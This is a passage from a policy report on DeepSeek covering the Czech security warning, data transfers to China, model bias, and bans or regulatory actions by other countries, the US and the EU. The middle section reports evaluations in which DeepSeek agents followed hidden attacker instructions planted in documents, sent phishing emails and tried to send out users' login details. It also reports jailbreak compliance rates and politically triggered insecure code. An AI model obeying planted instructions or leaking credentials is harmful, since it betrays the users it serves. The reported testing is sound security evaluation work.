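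The regulator also told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had already sent. DeepSeek partly accepted the recommendations and reopened downloads in South Korea on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded in November 2025, with corrective measures carried out.

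No known published retest shows whether DeepSeek fixed the encryption and certificate flaws. The apps tested in early 2025 are long out of date, so the flaws may or may not remain in the current version. An organisation that needs to know would have to test that version and repeat the test after each update.

DeepSeek (2026) still states that it directly collects, processes and stores personal data in China, in a policy dated 10 February 2026 that remained online in November. In some respects this policy permits more than the one NÚKIB read. DeepSeek's group companies may now process data to train foundation models, and DeepSeek may use European users' account, location and cookie data to improve and train its technology. European users can opt out of training, but Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, doubts that regulators can easily verify whether the company honours such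 requests.

DeepSeek also still uses Shumei, which received the unencrypted data in NowSecure's tests. DeepSeek's *DSeek Cookies Policy* (2026), dated July, lists two Shumei security cookies on the chat website, each lasting 400 days.

### Hidden use through the API

When another company's product uses DeepSeek's API, the flaws in DeepSeek's own app do not apply. DeepSeek still receives the text sent through the API, but it receives details of the user's phone only if the other company passes them on. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people who use such products, and leaves it to the developer to inform them.

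NÚKIB counts at least 20 Chinese state-owned enterprises that have integrated DeepSeek's products and almost 20 car industry companies that have partnered with it, some of which are joint ventures with Western brands. NÚKIB considers it very likely that Western companies with no Chinese connections will follow, especially if DeepSeek sells below cost. These figures overstate how much data flows to DeepSeek because NÚKIB does not separate companies that call DeepSeek's servers from those that run a downloaded model themselves. Tencent, one of its examples, has its own cloud and does not need DeepSeek's.

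### What remains when the model runs locally

Running a downloaded model on one's own computers solves the data problem almost completely. The prompts stay on the organisation's server, so DeepSeek cannot hand them over, lose them or train on them. NowSecure urged companies to ban the app and recommended that they instead run the model themselves or use it through a company such as Microsoft. The technical case for NÚKIB's exemption is therefore strong with respect to espionage through DeepSeek's servers.

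Running the model locally does not remove the political bias of its training, though. Besides the chatbot's answers on Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, NÚKIB warns of distortions that are hard to notice, which are more of a problem than an open refusal. But NÚKIB says it mentions censorship as context, "beyond the justification" for the warning. Bias was therefore never a formal ground for the warning, which is consistent with exempting a biased model that leaks nothing.

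The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured the bias by running downloaded DeepSeek models on its own machines, the situation the Czech exemption describes. According to Christakis, CAISI reported in October 2025 that the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. It concluded that the censorship appeared to be part of the model and not a filter on DeepSeek's website. In a later test with more questions, CAISI's parent institute, NIST (2025), scored models by the average share of Party talking points they agreed with. It cautioned against comparing those scores with the earlier ones.

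For most offices, the security results from the October evaluation matter more. CAISI tested models as agents, programs that read documents and carry out tasks on their own, by giving them documents containing hidden instructions from an attacker. DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow those instructions. In a simulation, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. Even the most robust DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. NÚKIB's exemption doesn't protect against this, because it only requires cutting the model off from DeepSeek's servers, and a hijacked agent would send the data elsewhere.

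CAISI also tested the models with 17 known techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The DeepSeek models then complied with 94–100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for the American models. This is a concern for society, but less so for a ministry whose staff are not making such requests.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* openly presents the results as a contest between American and Chinese products. Private researchers found similar weaknesses, however. In a test by the Finnish security company WithSecure, which Christakis also cites, attacks with planted instructions succeeded 77% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 27% against an OpenAI model. All these figures are for 2025 models. CAISI tested a newer model in April 2026, but the main finding in NIST's *CAISI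 Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) was that the model's abilities were about eight months behind the best available, which doesn't show whether it is easier or harder to hijack.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain politically sensitive details, even though these were irrelevant to the task. The American security company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of details about who the code was for and ran each prompt five times, 30,250 tests in all, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without the details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerabilities, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-source model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities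 rose to 27.2%, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. References to Uyghurs or the banned Falun Gong movement had similar effects.

The widely quoted "50%" is the relative increase, rounded up. The absolute rise is about eight percentage points, and CrowdStrike stresses that this is an average and does not affect every answer. The company also thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have set out to produce insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that CrowdStrike suspects an accident of training. Teaching the model to follow the Party's values may have led it to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected unrelated work. The result matters even though few Czech offices are likely to request software for a Tibetan power plant. CrowdStrike found the fault only by running thousands of tests, and nobody knows how many other faults have different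 triggers.

The risk also depends on where the model is downloaded from. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But it did find versions modified by third parties that could run arbitrary code on the user's computer when loaded. Hugging Face hosted more than a thousand R1 derivatives. Another company, HiddenLayer, noted that even the official model required users to let code supplied with it run. An office that picks a derivative because someone has trained the censorship out of it may therefore avoid a known bias but end up relying on files from someone it doesn't know.

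### Do the releases meet the source-code condition?

Whether DeepSeek's models meet the exemption's requirement for public source code depends on what counts as the source. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the code needed to run them, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It does not publish the training data, or everything needed to repeat the training, which is why CAISI calls V4 Pro "open-weight" and not open-source. The releases fail the condition if "source" is read strictly as whatever the makers built the model from, but pass if it is read more loosely as the program that the user runs.

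The looser reading better fits what the condition can achieve. Only the software around the weights can contact a server in Hangzhou, and a specialist can read that software line by line, provided the download contains no hidden code. Publishing the software therefore helps to prove that a local model is not sending data to China. It does not help much in checking the model's behaviour, because nobody can yet find a political bias or a hidden trigger by reading billions of weights. Even the full training data would be too large for an ordinary office to check.

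The warning does not cover locally run models, but an operator under the Cyber Security Act must still include them in its ordinary risk analysis. Based on the test results, sensible precautions are downloading the files from DeepSeek's official page, blocking all outside connections and not only those to DeepSeek, reviewing any code the model writes, and requiring a person's approval before it acts on emails or documents from strangers.

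## What have other countries and the EU done?

Most governments that have restricted DeepSeek only told their own staff not to use it at work, as the Czech government did. Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany used data-protection law against the app that the public uses. The United States used a procurement law to remove DeepSeek from its civilian agencies' computer systems. News reports tend to describe all of these measures as bans.

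### Device bans

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told public bodies on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and the cabinet confirmed a full public-sector ban on 3 February. The ministry objected that DeepSeek was a Chinese product that sent data across borders and could leak it. The ban also covers state schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is stricter than the Czech system, in which a power company must weigh the risk but may still use the product.

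Australia followed on 4 February. Stephanie Foster, head of the Department of Home Affairs, issued a binding direction under the government's protective security rules, citing an "unacceptable level of security risk". Departments and agencies had to find and remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and stop staff from reinstalling them. The direction did not cover private phones or state-owned corporations such as Australia Post. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic", but the government published far less of its reasoning than NÚKIB later did.

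Other device bans were narrower or relied on existing rules. The Dutch government applied its policy on apps from countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. Canada began with the mobile devices that its shared IT department manages. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices between 31 January and 11 February, and the governor of Texas banned several other Chinese apps at the same time. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

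None of these rules binds the public, and there is no sign that any of the governments has lifted them.

### Data-protection measures

A privacy regulator can stop a company from handling personal data unlawfully, though it cannot ban a product for endangering national security. For a chatbot that cannot work without that data, losing it has much the same effect as a ban.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected, why, and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. DeepSeek's argument was weak because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the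 EU. The company has apparently dropped the argument, since its 2026 privacy policy includes separate provisions for European users.

The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, a day before the order, but people who had already installed it could still open it. The Garante began an investigation and has not announced an end to the block. DeepSeek now deals with the Italian authorities. In January 2026 the competition authority closed a separate consumer-protection case after the company promised to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can invent facts.

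In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to pause new downloads from 15 February 2025 on the recommendation of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The website and installed apps continued to work. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Downloads resumed more than two months before the Czech warning. In the warning, NÚKIB still cites South Korea as a country where the app left the stores, but does not mention that it had returned. The ministries' separate blocks on government computers did not end when the app returned.

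In Germany, Meike Kamp, the data protection commissioner for the state of Berlin, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. The company did not comply. On 27 June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Kamp argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data were protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. Under this approach, the company has to prove that the data are safe, so Kamp did not need to show that Chinese intelligence had read any of them.

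This was a request, although some headlines made it sound like a German ban. Apple and Google must examine such a notice promptly and carefully, but they may reject it. Neither has announced removing the app, so the request has apparently failed so far. Kamp had few better options, because it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no office in the EU. Apple and Google, however, have large European businesses to protect.

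Kamp's legal ground is also open to dispute. The GDPR has strict rules on transferring data abroad, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, does not count it as a transfer when users give their data directly to a foreign company. DeepSeek's current policy describes its data collection in China as direct, which fits the EDPB's guidance. The GDPR's other duties, including those on security and transparency, would still apply.

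### Do ten countries show an objective risk?

NÚKIB cited other countries' measures in support of its own. It counted ten countries and territories that had acted by 4 April 2025: Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and several US states, which it treated as one. It argued that shared culture or geography could not fully explain concern in such a varied group, and that these countries were responding to an "objective identification and evaluation of the risk".

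The ten governments on the list differ in culture and geography, but their relations with China gave all of them reason to distrust a Chinese product before anyone examined it. Six are NATO members, counting the American states as the United States, and Australia and South Korea have defence treaties with Washington. China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020, after which India banned hundreds of Chinese apps. A similar measure by a country without such a reason for distrust would be more persuasive, but NÚKIB does not cite one.

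The ten decisions were probably not independent either. Many came within about two weeks, when little technical analysis was public. NowSecure published its study of the iOS app on 6 February 2025, after Italy, Taiwan, Texas and Australia had acted. Some of these governments may have had classified analyses, but allies share such material, so several decisions could be based on the same findings.

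Some of the measures also reveal little about DeepSeek in particular. India's finance ministry told its staff on 29 January to avoid AI tools on office devices. The instruction named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and was a precaution against leaking documents to any chatbot. Italy acted because DeepSeek failed to answer basic questions about its data, which was a good reason to intervene but did not show that anyone was spying.

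The South Korean case is the best evidence on the list for NÚKIB's concern about how DeepSeek handles data, because the regulator investigated the service and found unlawful transfers of users' data. But the regulator let the app return after the company made changes, which suggests that it considered at least some of the problems fixable.

So the number of countries is weaker evidence than NÚKIB claims, although governments that share an outlook can still be right about a risk. NÚKIB's prediction that more countries would act was better supported. The US government took the broadest measure a year later.

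### The American order

Individual American agencies began restricting DeepSeek in January 2025, when the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. In December 2025 Congress added two provisions to the annual defence act. One required the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. The other, *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application "or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. This provision also covers systems that contractors run for the agencies, and it requires exceptions for national security purposes and research.

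The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order covering the civilian agencies, dated 24 July 2026. The public learned of it only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it the next day as document 2026-21447.

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and can recommend excluding it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own systems. The order therefore leaves out national security systems, as Bot Mutiny reports.

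Civilian agencies may no longer buy products from DeepSeek or its affiliates, and these products are excluded from online marketplaces and lists of approved products. Agencies must also "immediately" remove the products they already have, including third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. DHS evidently expected removal to take time, because it encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and control outgoing data until they finish.

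Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, but Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the ban also applies to prime contractors and subcontractors serving the agencies. Federal purchasing rules generally forbid contractors to supply or use products under such an order in their work on federal contracts, but not in their other business.

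#### Models hosted outside China

The American order has no general exemption for locally run models, whereas both Czech measures do, and neither its purchasing ban nor its removal duty depends on where a model runs. DHS recognises that hosting matters, since it refers to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" when it describes the collection of personal data. But it also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would be a risk on any server.

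The order therefore appears to cover a DeepSeek model that an American cloud company runs in Virginia, as well as one that a civilian agency has downloaded to its own computers. A Czech ministry could use the downloaded model if it met the conditions of the exemption, and could at least argue that it was allowed to use the cloud version.

DHS gives weak reasons for going this far. It does not claim to have found malware in a model, and the iOS app flaws it also cites do not affect downloaded models. The better argument is that CAISI easily hijacked DeepSeek's models in its tests, and this weakness remains when a model runs in an American data centre.

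The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also unclear. Woollacott takes it to include any technology built with help from DeepSeek's models. An agency would then have to remove a payroll program if one of the supplier's programmers had asked DeepSeek to write part of it, and the agency could rarely find out whether this had happened. The phrase more plausibly means products that contain a DeepSeek model or send requests to one. Even under that reading, it is unclear whether the phrase covers another company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers. Such a model contains none of DeepSeek's weights but owes some of its abilities to them.

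#### Exceptions

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days after the order is issued and offer a "compelling justification". Bot Mutiny gives the effect on mission-critical work and the national interest as examples. The agency must also describe any other safeguards it proposes. CISA, which is part of DHS, approves or rejects the request.

If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public. If they run from its publication in the Federal Register, they end on 19 December 2026. DHS does not specify in the notice which date applies. The earlier one is more likely, because the agencies presumably received the order in July.

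There appears to be no standing exemption for research, although the Czech warning and the American intelligence provision both allow for one. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it would apparently need CISA's approval to keep testing DeepSeek's models.

#### The trade blacklist and China's protest

The DHS order keeps DeepSeek out of government offices but does not restrict its dealings with American companies outside federal work. The blacklisting that the White House held off on would have restricted them. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), published on 16 June, five weeks before DHS signed the order, reports that more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks also stayed off the blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export goods, software or technology to companies on that list. A listing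 could have made it harder for DeepSeek to obtain chips, but it would not by itself have stopped Americans from using its models.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, protested at the "overstretching" of national security at a routine briefing on 20 October and accused Washington of politicising technology and trade. Chan notes that Beijing had proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models the week before, so China also treats some AI models as too sensitive to trade freely. The American order appears to remain in force in December 2026.

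### What exists at EU level

There is no EU-wide ban on DeepSeek as of December 2026, either for the public or for national administrations.

The main reason is that the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU therefore has no general power to order a Czech or Spanish ministry to delete an app because of Chinese espionage. It can regulate data protection, the single market and the cyber security of essential services, all of which overlap with national security. The EU's highest court has also ruled that governments cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. But the intelligence services that assess threats such as DeepSeek are national, and their governments disagree about how far to confront China.

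The EU institutions can make rules for their own staff. The European Commission barred TikTok from work devices in February 2023, but there is no known public decision banning DeepSeek across all the institutions. Under Commission guidance from 2023, staff must not enter non-public information into any publicly available generative AI tool. Pasting an unpublished draft law into DeepSeek or ChatGPT would break that rule. Each institution manages its own cyber risks, so some may block DeepSeek without announcing it.

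Data-protection authorities coordinate, but each can act alone against DeepSeek. A technology company with a European headquarters normally deals with one lead regulator, often Ireland's. DeepSeek had no European headquarters when the Garante and Kamp acted, so neither had to wait for another country's regulator. In February 2025 the EDPB extended its ChatGPT task force to other AI services and agreed to set up a quick response team for urgent cases. These groups help regulators share information and align their positions, but they did not extend Italy's block across the EU.

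The AI Act does not exclude DeepSeek either. It imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and it does not apply to systems used solely for national security.

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that could eventually give the EU stronger powers. The proposal is aimed mainly at telecommunications equipment. It would allow the EU to designate countries that raise cyber security concerns and restrict "high-risk suppliers" from them in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. Mobile operators would have to remove these suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks.

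DeepSeek would not automatically fall under these restrictions. The EU would first have to treat it as a high-risk supplier, then decide that AI services like DeepSeek's were key components in a particular sector, and then restrict them. The restrictions would apply to operators of critical services, not to private users. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal, and there is no sign that they have.
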